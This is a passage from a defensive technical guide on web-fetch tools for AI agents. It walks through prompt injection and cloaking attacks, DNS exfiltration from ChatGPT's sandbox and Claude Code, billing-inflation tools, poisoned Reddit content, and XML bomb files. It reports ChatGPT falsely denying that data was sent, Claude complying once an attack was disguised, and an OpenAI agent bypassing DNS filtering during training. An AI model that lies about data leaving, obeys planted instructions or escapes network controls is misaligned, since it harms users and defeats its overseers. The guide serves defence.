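Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes this weakness in the environment where ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI had blocked ordinary internet connections from it, but domain name lookups still worked. The researchers built a customised version of ChatGPT that acted as a personal doctor, and a user gave it laboratory results. The lookups carried the patient's name and the model's medical assessment to the researchers' server. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not.

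The researchers also used the channel in reverse, putting commands into DNS answers and running them inside the environment. The attack required the user to paste in a malicious prompt or open a malicious customised version. OpenAI said it had already identified the underlying problem, and it completed its fix on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence of malicious use.

The size of a name limits how much one query can carry. Mockapetris (1987), in *Domain names*, the standard known as RFC 1035, allows 63 octets (bytes) for a label, which is a part between two dots, and 255 for a whole name. The total includes a length byte for each label and a zero byte at the end. For an attacker whose domain is as long as example.com, the calculation is:

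- The domain takes up 12 bytes with its two length bytes, and the final zero takes up one, which leaves 255 − 12 − 1 = 242.
- Three full labels and a shorter one fill this space exactly, since 3 × (63 + 1) + (49 + 1) = 242.
- Without the length bytes, 3 × 63 + 49 = 238 characters remain for data.

DNS ignores whether letters are capital or small, so a sender who wants reliable delivery might use an alphabet of 32 symbols, each encoding five bits. A query then carries 238 × 5 ÷ 8, or about 148 bytes, which is enough for a typical password or API key (a secret that gives a program access to a paid service or an account). A 10-kilobyte document would take 68 queries, or slightly more with numbering to put the pieces back in order.

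### Claude Code's pre-approved commands

Claude Code normally asks the user before it runs a command, but in 2025 it made exceptions for a built-in list of commands considered safe. *Claude Code*, a post on Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, reports that the list included ping, nslookup, host and dig. The last three look up DNS records. Ping tests whether a machine responds, but it has to look up the machine's name first.

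Rehberger planted an instruction in a source code file. When Claude Code analysed the file, it read an API key from the project's .env file, where developers often keep such secrets, and ran ping on a domain name that contained the key. It didn't need approval for either step. Rehberger also leaked environment variables, settings that often include credentials.

Claude refused his first, more direct attempts and would not contact domains known for security testing. It complied when he disguised the purpose and used an ordinary domain.

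Rehberger reported the flaw, now CVE-2025-55284, on 26 May 2025, and by 6 June Anthropic had reported it fixed. He had proposed removing the four commands from the allowlist so that a person would have to approve them. His post and OSV's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025) both give 1.0.4 as the first fixed version, but neither describes the change to the list. OSV attributes the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands" and rates its severity 7.1 out of 10. The four commands probably looked safe because they don't change anything on the computer.

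### Defences and their costs

| Defence | What it stops | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lookup tool, and no resolver for the agent's code | Lookups the agent makes directly | Lookups that a fetch tool or proxy makes for it | The agent can't diagnose mail or domain problems, and software installation may need a proxy |
| Allowlist of names | Queries for an attacker's own domain | Names under a permitted domain that a stranger controls | Someone has to maintain the list, and it rules out open browsing |
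| Controlled resolver | Private addresses in answers, unneeded record types, known malicious domains | New domains with ordinary-looking names | Someone has to run it, and some legitimate internal names stop working |
| Query limits | Large transfers | Short secrets | Pages that load material from many hosts may fail |

A controlled resolver works only if the agent's code can't use a different one. Digital Watch warns that encrypted DNS makes harmful queries harder to detect, so the network also has to block outside resolvers, including those that accept queries over HTTPS.

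Query limits are the weakest of the four. With a limit of 60 queries a minute, an attacker could still receive 8,880 bytes a minute (60 × 148), or roughly 1,500 words of plain text, and an API key fits in a single query. Limiting the length of names slows the transfer further, but it can break services that use long automatically generated names.

An agent that only runs code rarely needs to resolve names itself. Its developer can remove the resolver and send the few necessary connections through a proxy that allows only an exact list of hostnames. Restricting DNS protects much less when an agent has a general fetch tool, because the agent can put the same data in the rest of the URL. Such an agent still needs the address check and pinning, which protect internal machines.

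In September 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent had got past DNS filtering during training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Such filtering is therefore not enough on its own to contain an agent. OpenAI has since limited the names that the environment can look up and added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI considers the new protections sufficient to resume training, but it concedes that future models may find other gaps, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026).

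## Content types, size limits and incomplete pages

A public address that passes every check can still return a small compressed file designed to fill the machine's memory when decompressed. It can also return a cookie notice instead of the article the user expected. This is a common accident rather than an attack, but a simple tool passes the notice to the model as if it were the page.

### Checks before parsing

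An HTTP response consists of a three-digit status code, headers and a body. A tool can check five things before it gives the body to a parser, which turns the body into text.

1. The status code. 200 means success, 404 that the page doesn't exist, 403 that the server refuses access and 429 that the client has sent too many requests. Error responses usually have a body too, and a tool that ignores the code may return "page not found" as the text of the article.
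2. The declared content type. The Content-Type header names the format, such as text/html or application/pdf. The tool refuses any format that is not on a short list.
3. The leading bytes. Many formats begin with a fixed signature: "%PDF-" for a PDF, "PK" for a ZIP archive, "MZ" for a Windows program. If the signature contradicts the declared type, the tool stops.
4. The character encoding, which determines which bytes stand for which letters. With the wrong one, "£50" can become "Â£50" and a Japanese page turns into nonsense. Any filter for hostile text has to scan the same decoded text that the model will receive.
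5. The length. A Content-Length header above the limit lets the tool refuse before it downloads anything, but the tool also has to count the bytes as they arrive.

The declared content type is unreliable because server software often derives it from the file name, so mistakes are common, and an attacker can set it to anything. File signatures don't always identify the type either. HTML and plain text have none, a Word document has the same signature as a ZIP archive because it is one, and a skilled attacker can build a file that is valid in two formats.

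The Content-Length header is also unreliable. Many servers leave it out for pages they generate on request, and for a compressed response it gives the compressed size. If the stated length is too large, the client waits for bytes that never come, and if it is too small, the client normally stops early and loses the end of the page. Requesting the headers in advance doesn't help, because the server can respond differently to the request for the page itself.

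| What arrives | How the tool treats it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PDF | As plain text | Thousands of meaningless characters fill the context window |
| ZIP archive | As a folder to unpack | The contents fill the disk, or file names containing "../" place files outside the intended folder |
| SVG image | As a harmless picture | SVG is XML text that can contain scripts and further URLs, which the drawing program may request without any address check |
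| Program | As a document to save and open | The machine runs it |

SVG files and feeds are both XML, so a short file of either kind can expand enormously in the parser. A parser suited to the content type can still fail. PDF libraries, for example, are large programs, and a malformed file may trigger a bug in one. It is therefore safest to run a parser in a separate process with no network access and its own limits on memory and time.

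### A separate limit for each resource

A limit on one resource does little to protect another, so a fetch tool needs several.

| Limit | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Bytes received | A very long download fills the memory or disk |
| Bytes after decompression | A small download expands to many times its size |
| Total time | A server sends one byte every few seconds and keeps the connection open for hours |
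| Redirects | Two URLs redirect to each other for ever |
| Parser memory and time | A small file with thousands of nested elements exhausts the parser |
| Tokens returned | One page fills the context window |
| Calls per task | The agent fetches page after page and the bill grows |

The time limit has to cover the whole request. Many HTTP clients limit only the pause between two pieces of data, so a slow server can keep a request open indefinitely by sending data just often enough.

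The sample settings in OpenClaw's *web fetch*, the documentation of an open-source agent, limit a fetch to a 2 MB response, 30 seconds, three redirects and 50,000 characters of output (about 12,500 tokens). Strands Agents' *strands.vended tools.web fetch.web fetch* describes a tool that has its own byte and character limits but leaves redirects and other network settings to the HTTP client its operator supplies. A developer who uses it has to check that client's defaults too.

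### A decompression bomb

Web servers often compress pages to save bandwidth, and the client unpacks them automatically. The common gzip format uses the DEFLATE method, which replaces repeated text with short instructions to copy an earlier passage. Each instruction copies at most 258 bytes and takes up at least two bits, so the maximum compression ratio is 258 × 8 ÷ 2 = 1,032 to 1. A file containing only zeros can get close to this ratio, though ordinary pages compress far less.

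Suppose a tool accepts downloads of up to 10 MB, and an attacker sends 10 MB of compressed zeros. At a ratio of roughly 1,000 to 1, they unpack to

10 MB × 1,000 = 10,000 MB = 10 GB.

Many small servers have less memory than that, and the operating system may then stop the tool, ending every other request the tool was handling. The download limit doesn't prevent this because the attacker stayed within it.

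A tool can defend against decompression bombs by unpacking the response in small pieces and stopping when the output reaches a set limit. If the attacker's file expands 1,000 to 1, a tool with a 20 MB output limit would stop after reading about 20 kB of it. Brotli, a newer format, allows ratios far above 1,000 to 1. Some HTTP libraries unpack the whole body before returning it, so checking the size of the result is too late. A server can also compress a body several times over, so the limit has to apply to every layer.

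### What a long page costs

A page that is small as a download can still be too long for a model. At Anthropic's rate of about 2,500 tokens per 10 kB, a 1 MB text page comes to

1,000 kB ÷ 10 kB × 2,500 = 250,000 tokens.

A page this long would overflow a context window of 200,000 tokens. A model with a larger window could read it, but the user would pay for the whole page when they might need only one paragraph.

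The user usually pays more than once, because the surrounding program sends the whole conversation to the model again with every call. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for the total. If a conversation starts with P tokens and each tool result adds T tokens, then N model calls process

N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T tokens.

With an opening prompt of 5,000 tokens, pages of 10,000 tokens and 20 calls, this makes 100,000 + 1,900,000, or two million tokens. The pages themselves contain only 190,000. Doubling the number of calls to 40 quadruples the total to eight million. (Providers often charge less for input they have processed recently, which lowers the bill but doesn't change this pattern.)

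An attacker can exploit this growth to run up someone else's bill. Zhang and colleagues built malicious tools that returned padded but plausible results, usually with a reason to call again. In 243 runs across six model families, the total input reached up to 14,293 times that of the first call. The most expensive attack session still cost only $3.40 at list prices, compared with at most $0.025 for an ordinary one. A company could ignore one such session, but would notice the cost if it ran thousands of sessions a day.

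*Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes an attack that is harder to spot because the agent completes its task correctly, but only after a long chain of unnecessary tool calls. Zhang and colleagues quote a peak of 658 times the normal output for this attack.

Both attacks assume that the attacker controls a tool. Someone who only writes web pages has less power, since a fetch tool the attacker doesn't control can cut off a long page, and the agent has to choose to fetch the next page. But the threat model in *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) includes outside documents, and padding in a document raises the cost of every later call while it stays in the context window.

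Strict limits also stop legitimate work. When Zhang and colleagues capped spending at $0.10 per session, an agent running on Mistral Small 4 completed 13 of 24 tasks. It completed 22 when the program released more money as the agent made progress. Deleting old tool results takes little compute but often makes the task fail. In tests with two providers, agents that needed earlier results completed only 2 of 12 tasks after deletion. When the results were shortened instead, they completed 10 with one provider and 11 with the other. For a fetch tool, these results suggest replacing an old page with a short extract and its URL instead of deleting it.

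### Anthropic's web fetch tool

Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, the Chinese edition of its documentation as of November 2026, describes the limits of the newest version of its fetch tool, web_fetch_20260318. The tool accepts only plain text, HTML and PDF. It also rejects URLs longer than 250 characters, which can rule out some search links and temporary download links.

Developers can set a maximum number of tokens per page, and the tool cuts off anything beyond it. The limit is approximate and doesn't apply to PDFs, which Anthropic rejects only if they would take the request over separate limits on page count and size. A developer who sets the maximum to 5,000 tokens may therefore still receive a 125,000-token research paper. The tool has no default limit on the number of fetches. If the developer sets one, failed fetches count towards it.

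Since the February 2026 version, Claude can write and run code that filters a page before the text enters the context window. This makes it possible to search a very long page without paying for all of its tokens. But Claude has to decide what to keep before it has read the page, so a filter for prices might discard the footnote on delivery charges. Text that passes the filter is still untrusted.

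When a fetch fails, Anthropic's API still returns status 200 because the call to Claude succeeded, and it puts an error code in the response body. A developer who monitors only status codes will therefore miss failed fetches. The next steps in the table below are suggestions and do not come from the documentation.

| Error code | Cause | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| invalid_tool_input | Malformed URL, or a scheme other than http or https | Correct the URL |
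| url_too_long | More than 250 characters | Look for a shorter link |
| url_not_allowed | A domain rule, a private address, the site's robots.txt file (its rules for automated visitors) or an apparent password in the URL | Tell the user and don't retry |
| url_not_in_prior_context | The URL has not appeared in a permitted part of the conversation | Ask the user for the link |
| url_not_accessible | HTTP error | Retry once, then try another source |
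| too_many_requests | Rate limit | Wait |
| unsupported_content_type | Not text, HTML or PDF | Look for another format |
| content_too_large | A PDF that exceeds the page or size limit | Remove earlier PDFs or images from the conversation |
| max_uses_exceeded | The developer's limit on fetches | Answer from the pages already read and state what is missing |
| unavailable | Internal error | Retry later |

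A deleted page, a refusal and a brief server fault all produce the error code url_not_accessible, although only the fault is likely to go away on a retry. None of the codes covers a website that returns status 200 without the article.

Pages that load their text with JavaScript are a frequent cause of incomplete results. In June 2026, the English edition of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* still included a warning that the tool did not support such pages. The November edition no longer has the warning, but it doesn't state that the tool now runs scripts, so developers who depend on such pages should test the tool on them.

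### How a token limit cut off a tutorial

Agent Ecosystem Testing, a small independent project, tried Anthropic's web fetch tool on a few pages of software documentation and published exact measurements of the returned text in *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Raw*. On a short page of 25,925 characters, the first heading came after 21,009, so menus and links took up 81% of the text. The site's Markdown version of the page had only 6,024 characters, and its heading came after 314.

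The project then fetched a long tutorial with a limit of 5,000 tokens. The text stopped in the middle of a link in the navigation menu, before the tutorial began. The project considers the limit quite inaccurate because the tool returned 17,186 characters, but the limit is in tokens. At about 3.4 characters per token, which is plausible for a menu full of links, the tool returned close to 5,000 tokens.

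In Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, Claude reported that it had received a title, a preview notice and the placeholder for a drop-down menu from a long tutorial page. The instructions were missing because the page loaded them with scripts. A higher size limit would hardly have helped. Without a limit, the tool returned 20,696 characters, but 97.5% of them came before the first heading, which left about 500 for the tutorial.

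The longer text also broke off mid-word, and Agent Ecosystem Testing infers that the tool has an undocumented default limit. It may, but the limit can't be a fixed number of characters near 20,700, since the tool returned more than that for the short page. A limit on the page's size before conversion would fit both results.

These findings come from single fetches of a handful of pages, apparently with an earlier version of the tool, so they can't establish how often pages lose their text. They do show how easily a model misjudges the loss. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Platform Comparisons* reports that Claude blamed the missing text on JavaScript and overlooked the truncation.

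Truncation can cause errors without any attacker. A contract may list its exceptions on the last page, and a model that receives only the opening can give a confident and wrong answer. Tools can tell the model that more text exists and let it ask for the rest, but it may not ask. *Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) found no case in its logs of a coding agent requesting a second part after a truncated result. The logs come from one piece of software that connects agents to services such as project trackers, and nobody has confirmed the finding elsewhere. Agent Ecosystem Testing saw a milder form of the problem in the programming tool Windsurf, where agents often read all of a document split into up to about 14 parts but only sampled a document split into 50 or more.

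The choice of which part of a page to return first therefore matters a great deal. Petrova and colleagues gave five models shortened lists of files and asked which file a programmer would need to change. Putting the right file at the top of the list more often made no significant difference to accuracy. They conclude that the right file must be in the shortened list, but that its position there doesn't matter. A fetch tool should therefore remove menus before it counts tokens, then select the passages that match the user's question.

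The tool should still report every cut. *Stratum* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, has a rule that "no tool ever silently truncates", and each reply includes the part number, the total and the remaining token budget. Agents may ignore such notices, so the surrounding program can also require them to read further. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) cites work by Roh and Han in which rejecting answers from agents that had not read the passages they retrieved raised accuracy.

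### Successful responses without the page

*When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (Zhang, 2026), a much larger study independent of the billing study, measured how often pages arrive without their main content. In October 2026, Zhang requested 7,293 pages with a simple client that runs no scripts and again with an automated browser. The simple client received status 200 for 60.2% of the pages, but 20.9% of those responses did not contain the page's main content.

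A language model assigned the labels, and its count is probably somewhat too high. When a second model reviewed a sample, the estimate for one part of the data fell from 25.5% to 20.0% (95% confidence interval 13.3% to 27.7%). In a blind check, a person agreed with the second model on 47 of 57 pages. This evidence supports no estimate more precise than "about one in five".

The table below shows what the simple client received with status 200. It includes responses to random addresses that Zhang made up to see how sites handle missing pages.

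| What the response contained | Number |
|---|---|
| The main content | 3,575 |
| A frame with menus but no article or product | 354 |
| An error page or a different page, such as the homepage | 341 |
| A bot check or captcha | 159 |
| A refusal, for example because of the visitor's country | 83 |
| A placeholder on an unused domain | 27 |
| Only a cookie or consent notice | 21 |

The share of unusable responses was highest, at 26.3%, for the 10,000 most popular sites. It was lowest, at 9.8%, for pages that site owners list for AI systems in a file called llms.txt, although Zhang had selected sites whose links were known to work. Among the sites that answered a request for a made-up address, 13.1% returned a status code of 200, which signals success. The model labelled 28 of those 172 responses as ordinary content. A tool cannot tell from the text alone that such a page is the wrong one,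 so it has to compare the page with the address it requested.

These mistakes can distort an agent's conclusions. Zhang checked whether web pages cited in expert-reviewed answers still supported the claims. When every 200 response was treated as the real page, 21.9% of the sources appeared to have changed and no longer supported their claims, but the true figure was 5.8%. An agent that checks references could similarly accuse an author of a false citation because the publisher had sent the agent a bot check instead of the cited page.

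Zhang caught 79% of unusable pages with three simple checks, at a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The checks were whether the text is very short, whether a deep link redirects to the homepage, and whether the page closely resembles what the site returns for a made-up address. At those rates, a tool that received 1,000 responses, 200 of them unusable, would catch 158, miss 42 and wrongly flag about 40 good pages. Models that read the text caught slightly more unusable pages but raised more than twice as many false alarms.

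A tool can then load the flagged pages in a browser. This took a median of 19.7 seconds in Zhang's tests, against 1.6 for a simple request, which is a good reason not to do it for every page. The browser also needs the traffic controls described earlier. In the tests, the browser failed on 6.5% of the pages that the simple client had received correctly, often because it returned no text or got a block page.

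Some tools try to get past bot checks. When its own text extraction fails, OpenClaw can retry the page through an outside service in a "bot-circumvention mode". This may recover the page, but it gives the URL to another company and may bypass the site owner's block on bots. Telling the user that the site refused the request avoids both problems.

### Stale copies

A complete page may still be out of date. Anthropic's tool can return a stored copy unless the developer turns the cache off, an option added in the March 2026 version. Anthropic recommends turning it off only when the user asks for fresh content or the source changes quickly, because a new request takes longer. OpenClaw keeps copies for 15 minutes by default. A stored copy makes little difference for a manual, but it can mislead someone who wants a share price or the status of a security flaw.

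Turning off the cache guarantees a fresh download, but the page itself may be out of date. *AgentHeal* (2026), a test of how web agents deal with inaccessible pages, includes pages that load normally but contain data that has been superseded. The retrieval time doesn't show whether a page is outdated, so the model also needs any publication date the tool can find on the page.

### What the tool should tell the model

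Zhang argues that agents should report the outcome of a fetch explicitly instead of inferring it from the status code. A useful report for a general fetch tool would contain the following fields.

| Field | Example | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Requested and final URL | Requested /guide/setup, received the homepage | Summarising the wrong page |
| Status and outcome | 200, probably a bot check | Citing a block page as an article |
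| Extent | Characters 1 to 20,000 of 84,000 | Taking the opening for the whole text |
| Source of the copy | Cache, 14 minutes old | Reporting an old price as current |
| Retrieval time | 3 November 2026, 09:12 UTC | Treating a later change as an error in the answer |

Anthropic's tool returns a URL and a retrieval time with each page, but its documentation lists no field for truncation or caching. Anthropic also doesn't specify whether the URL is the one before or after redirects, or whether a cached page's retrieval time is the time of the original download.

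The tool has to generate these fields itself and keep them separate from the page's text. Otherwise a page's author could add a line stating that the text is complete and current, and the model might mistake it for the tool's report.

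## Turning pages and feeds into text

After a fetch tool receives a complete page, it has to convert the page into a form a model can read. Web pages arrive as HTML, in which tags mark headings, paragraphs and links, and style rules tell the browser how to display them. Visitors see only the displayed page. The tool's developer chooses which form the model receives, and in some forms the model can't tell visible text from hidden text.

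### Five forms of a page

| Form | What survives | What the model loses |
|---|---|---|
| Raw markup | All text in the file, including comments, metadata and hidden elements, with the tags around it | The effect of style rules stored in other files |
| Plain text | The words between the tags | Headings, link addresses, table columns and every sign that text was hidden |
| Markdown | The words, headings, links, lists and simple tables | Colours, sizes and every sign that text was hidden |
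| Accessibility tree | The role, label and state of each element | Layout, colour and the purpose of unlabelled buttons |
| Screenshot | Whatever the browser draws, including text inside pictures | Link addresses and anything outside the captured area |

Raw markup preserves the most evidence, but the model has to work out what the style rules do. It also uses many tokens. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a single form field, "Total Weight (kg)", that takes up more than 100 lines of HTML. Agent Ecosystem Testing reports that in Claude Code, style rules used up all the space available for a page's content.

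Browsers build the accessibility tree for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind users. In the tree, the weight field shrinks to a few lines. The browsing agent WebSurfer works mainly from the tree, while the agent Browser Use parses the HTML, according to *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026). The tree's quality depends on the site's labels, which many developers don't make the effort to write. A page's author can also use labels to include text that sighted visitors never see.

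A screenshot comes closest to what the user sees, but it also shows the model any text inside pictures, which a filter that scans HTML will miss. *Mind the Web* (2025) describes how attackers can put instructions into the images in adverts, comments and posts. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found no significant change in attack success when screenshots accompanied the accessibility tree, so giving the model a second representation of the page doesn't necessarily help it.

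### A bakery's page in three forms

Here is the markup of a made-up page with a white background.

```html
<title>Opening hours</title>
<meta name="description" content="A bakery by the harbour">
<!-- Update before Easter -->
<h1>Opening hours</h1>
<p>Open <span style="text-decoration:line-through">8</span> 9 to 5.</p>
<p style="display:none">Closed for repairs this week.</p>
<p style="color:white">Free coffee on Fridays.</p>
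<button aria-label="Call the bakery"><img src="phone.svg" alt=""></button>
```

A simple converter that strips the tags produces this plain text:

```
Opening hours
Opening hours
Open 8 9 to 5.
Closed for repairs this week.
Free coffee on Fridays.
```

The accessibility tree, slightly simplified, looks like this:

```
document "Opening hours"
  heading "Opening hours"
  paragraph "Open 8 9 to 5."
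  paragraph "Free coffee on Fridays."
  button "Call the bakery"
```

A visitor sees the heading, the hours with the 8 crossed out, and a button with a picture of a phone. The notice about repairs is probably left over from an earlier week. The markup hides it with "display:none", so the browser doesn't display it and the accessibility tree leaves it out. In the plain text it is an ordinary sentence, and a model could tell the user that the bakery is closed.

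The sentence about coffee is white text on a white background, so visitors can't see it either. The browser still treats it as displayed, and it appears in the tree with nothing to mark it as invisible. Both converted forms also lose the line through the 8. A Markdown version would contain the same sentences as the plain text, with a mark for the heading.

### Where websites put text for machines

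Unlike the bakery, many sites hide text on purpose for AI systems to find. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for almost 4,000 known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines, checked the matches by hand or in groups, and were left with 15,387 instructions aimed at AI systems.

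| Location | Instructions found |
|---|---|
| HTTP headers, which the server sends before the page | 7,887 |
| HTML elements | 4,608 |
| Structured data, such as product details for search engines | 1,996 |
| Comments | 675 |
| Page titles and metadata, including tags for link previews | 221 |

Browsers don't draw headers, comments or structured data on the page. When Khodayari and colleagues reloaded the pages with instructions in HTML elements, they still found 2,939 of the 4,608, and 2,703 of those were invisible to visitors. Site operators had written about 80% of the instructions in the crawl data. Many wanted to protect their content from AI systems or to detect bots, so hidden text is often not an attack on the user.

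These numbers are a minimum, because the search could find only blunt wording from an existing list. It would also have missed pages that show their instructions only to agents.

### Cloaking

A server that recognises an agent can send it a different page from the one people get. This is called cloaking, and dishonest sites have long used it to deceive search engines. The attack on Claude's stored memories relied on it.

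Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, tested cloaking with a small internal website at the software company JFrog. Human visitors saw ordinary documentation for programmers. When the server recognised an agent, it sent a page with instructions to provide a secret key from the user's computer as proof of identity, including the command for reading the key. Zychlinski tried this on the programming tool Cursor with Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reports that the attack succeeded "in all cases".

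He doesn't say how many attempts he made, and he didn't test whether the same page would have worked without cloaking. The result shows that three models from 2025 complied with a fairly suspicious request. Cloaking hid that request from anyone who checked the site in a normal browser.

*OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025), from the security company SPLX, describes a cloaking attack that gave the model no instructions. Researchers put the résumés of five fictional job applicants online. One applicant's page showed AI visitors inflated job titles and extra achievements. OpenAI's Atlas browser scored her at 88 out of 100 and ranked her first. When the researchers gave the same model the résumés that people see, she scored 26 and came last.

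The second set came from local files, so both the text and its delivery changed. But the other four applicants got the same scores both times, which suggests that the delivery made little difference. SPLX sells protection against such attacks and reports no repeat runs. The result is still believable because the mechanism is simple and a recruiter would also prefer the better résumé.

Both demonstrations depend on recognising the agent, which is easy at present. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six web agents, several older automation tools and human visitors to test sites early in 2026. They compared network addresses, the opening messages of encrypted connections and browser properties, which together distinguished all six agents from people and from each other. They left out chat assistants that fetch pages with simple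 requests, because servers can easily detect those.

Zychlinski suggests that agents randomise these signals to blend in with human visitors. But in Fayolle and colleagues' tests, "stealth" modes often made agents easier to detect because the altered settings were inconsistent with each other. Disguising agents also takes away site owners' ability to refuse them.

Cloaking is hard to investigate afterwards because, as *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out, people who check a report's citations will see clean pages. Shared copies could make this worse. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answer one customer's question from a page fetched for another. After a page changed, Anthropic and xAI could keep using the old version for a day or more. The researchers didn't test cloaked pages, but a server could presumably affect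 several users by sending a hostile version once, then go back to the clean one.

A tool can fetch a page a second time with an ordinary browser's identity and compare the results. This doubles the requests and raises false alarms, because many pages change often. Of 763 popular homepages that Chen and colleagues watched for a day, 196 typically changed at least once every half hour. Servers also vary pages by country or block automated browsers for ordinary reasons. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) found that 46% of sites check for properties that only automated browsers have. The comparison is therefore best kept for pages that an important decision depends on. Storing the exact text that the agent read takes far fewer resources and lets an investigator compare it with the live page.

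### What sanitising can and can't remove

Sanitising means removing risky content from a page before the model reads it. Headers, comments and scripts are easy to remove, and many converters already remove them. Chen and colleagues put codes into script blocks, including the JSON-LD format that sites use for structured data, and none of the codes appeared in answers from OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Removing headers, comments and scripts also removes most of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found, but the model may also lose useful facts. About 40% of the popular homepages that Chen and colleagues checked contain JSON-LD, which often holds prices or publication dates.

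Text hidden by styling is harder to remove. A simple sanitiser deletes elements marked "display:none" or "visibility:hidden", but only 281 of the 2,703 invisible instructions used either setting. The table shows the most common methods, and a single instruction often used several.

| Method | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Text in nearly the same colour as the background | 2,397 |
| Another element on top of the text | 1,860 |
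| Text outside the visible part of the page | 1,802 |
| Tiny letters | 1,358 |

To detect these methods, a tool has to load the page in a browser and measure the result before it strips the tags. Zychlinski recommends both stripping tags and removing hidden elements, but once the tags are gone, no program can tell which sentences were hidden. This loss may be why the models in Khodayari and colleagues' tests obeyed injected instructions most often when they received plain text.

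Strict rules for removing hidden text also delete text that users need. Many help pages hide each answer until the visitor clicks the question, so a strict rule would delete the answers. A rule against text that is visible only after scrolling would remove most of a long article. Khodayari and colleagues counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the usual minimum for accessible body text. That threshold is reasonable for instructions they had already identified, but as a general filter it would delete the pale grey captions on many legitimate sites.

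Even single characters cause this problem. Unicode, the standard list of characters for computers, includes some that have no visible shape, and an attacker can spell out a message in them. A tool can remove them all, but this damages Persian text, which needs one of them for correct spelling, and the Scottish flag emoji, which contains several.

A good compromise is to drop headers, comments and scripts by default, extract a few known values such as the date, and return text hidden by styling in a separate, labelled field. The model can then answer a question about a collapsed help page without mistaking hidden text for the main article. The label doesn't prevent the model from following instructions in the hidden text, so the agent's permissions still matter.

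No sanitiser can remove an instruction or a false claim written in normal, visible prose. SPLX's résumé, for example, contained nothing to strip out. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) tested a similar weakness in agents that write long reports from many sources. These agents repeatedly retrieved the same pages from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, where outsiders can add text. A short addition to one of these pages could get an agent to recommend the attacker's product in answers to many different questions. When the attacker poisoned a whole Reddit forum, the agents cited the planted text in 30% to 53% of cases, although it made up 0.5% to 4% of what they retrieved. Simple checks for unusual text did not reliably detect the planted text.

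### Feeds and the "billion laughs"

A feed is an XML file, so it needs a different converter from a web page. XML looks like HTML, but whoever writes the file can define their own tags and abbreviations. Feed readers usually turn each item into a title, a link, a date and a description.

Commercial fetch tools handle feeds inconsistently. Chen and colleagues tested four services on 226 public XML files, of which 55 were feeds and the rest were sitemaps, which list a site's pages. OpenAI's tool rejected 98% of the files because of their declared content type. Anthropic's tool read most of them, although its documentation doesn't list XML. xAI's tool returned 47% of the files declared as text/xml as a single line each, which makes it harder to see where one item ends and the next begins. Developers who want reliable results therefore often parse feeds themselves, which exposes them to two old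 weaknesses of XML.

XML lets an author define abbreviations, called entities, at the top of a file. If the author defines "pub" as "Example Press", the parser replaces every "&pub;" with the full name. An entity can contain other entities, which is how the "billion laughs" file grows when parsed. It defines the three-byte string "lol" and then nine more entities, each of which contains the previous one ten times.

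| Entity | Copies of "lol" | Size after expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Starting string | 1 | 3 bytes |
| 1st | 10 | 30 bytes |
| 2nd | 100 | 300 bytes |
| 3rd | 1,000 | 3 kB |
| 6th | 1,000,000 | 3 MB |
| 9th | 1,000,000,000 | 3 GB |

The parser expands a file of about one kilobyte into 3 GB of text. Programs that store each character in four bytes would need 12 GB. Limits on download size and decompression don't help, because the file is small until the parser expands it.

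Limiting how deeply entities can be nested doesn't fully solve the problem either. An attacker can define one entity of 50,000 characters and use it 50,000 times. With a three-character reference such as "&a;", the file is only about 200 kB, but it expands to 50,000 × 50,000 bytes, or 2.5 GB.

The second weakness is the external entity, whose definition gives an address instead of text. The parser inserts whatever it finds there. If the address begins with "file:", the parser may read a password file from the disk, and if it begins with "http:", it may call the metadata service. The fetch tool's address check doesn't cover this request because the parser makes it. The result can end up in an item's description and so in the context window, and a hijacked agent could then send it on.

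Authors define both kinds of entity in a document type definition (DTD), which a line beginning with "DOCTYPE" introduces. A parser that refuses every file with such a line is safe from both attacks. The setting has a different name in each library:

- In Java's standard parser, the developer turns on the feature "disallow-doctype-decl".
- In .NET's XmlReader, the developer sets DtdProcessing to Prohibit.
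- In Python, the defusedxml library rejects entity definitions by default and all DTDs with forbid_dtd=True.

In libxml2, a parser that many other programs build on, the option NOENT tells the parser to expand entities, although the name sounds as if it turns them off.

The two current feed formats, RSS 2.0 and Atom, don't need a DTD, so a tool loses little by refusing DTDs. Some old RSS 0.91 feeds do begin with a DOCTYPE line. A tool that has to read them can accept the line but block external entities and external DTDs, cap total entity expansion, and run the parser without network access. SVG images, sitemaps and Word documents also contain XML and need the same settings.

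### A feed that turns hostile later

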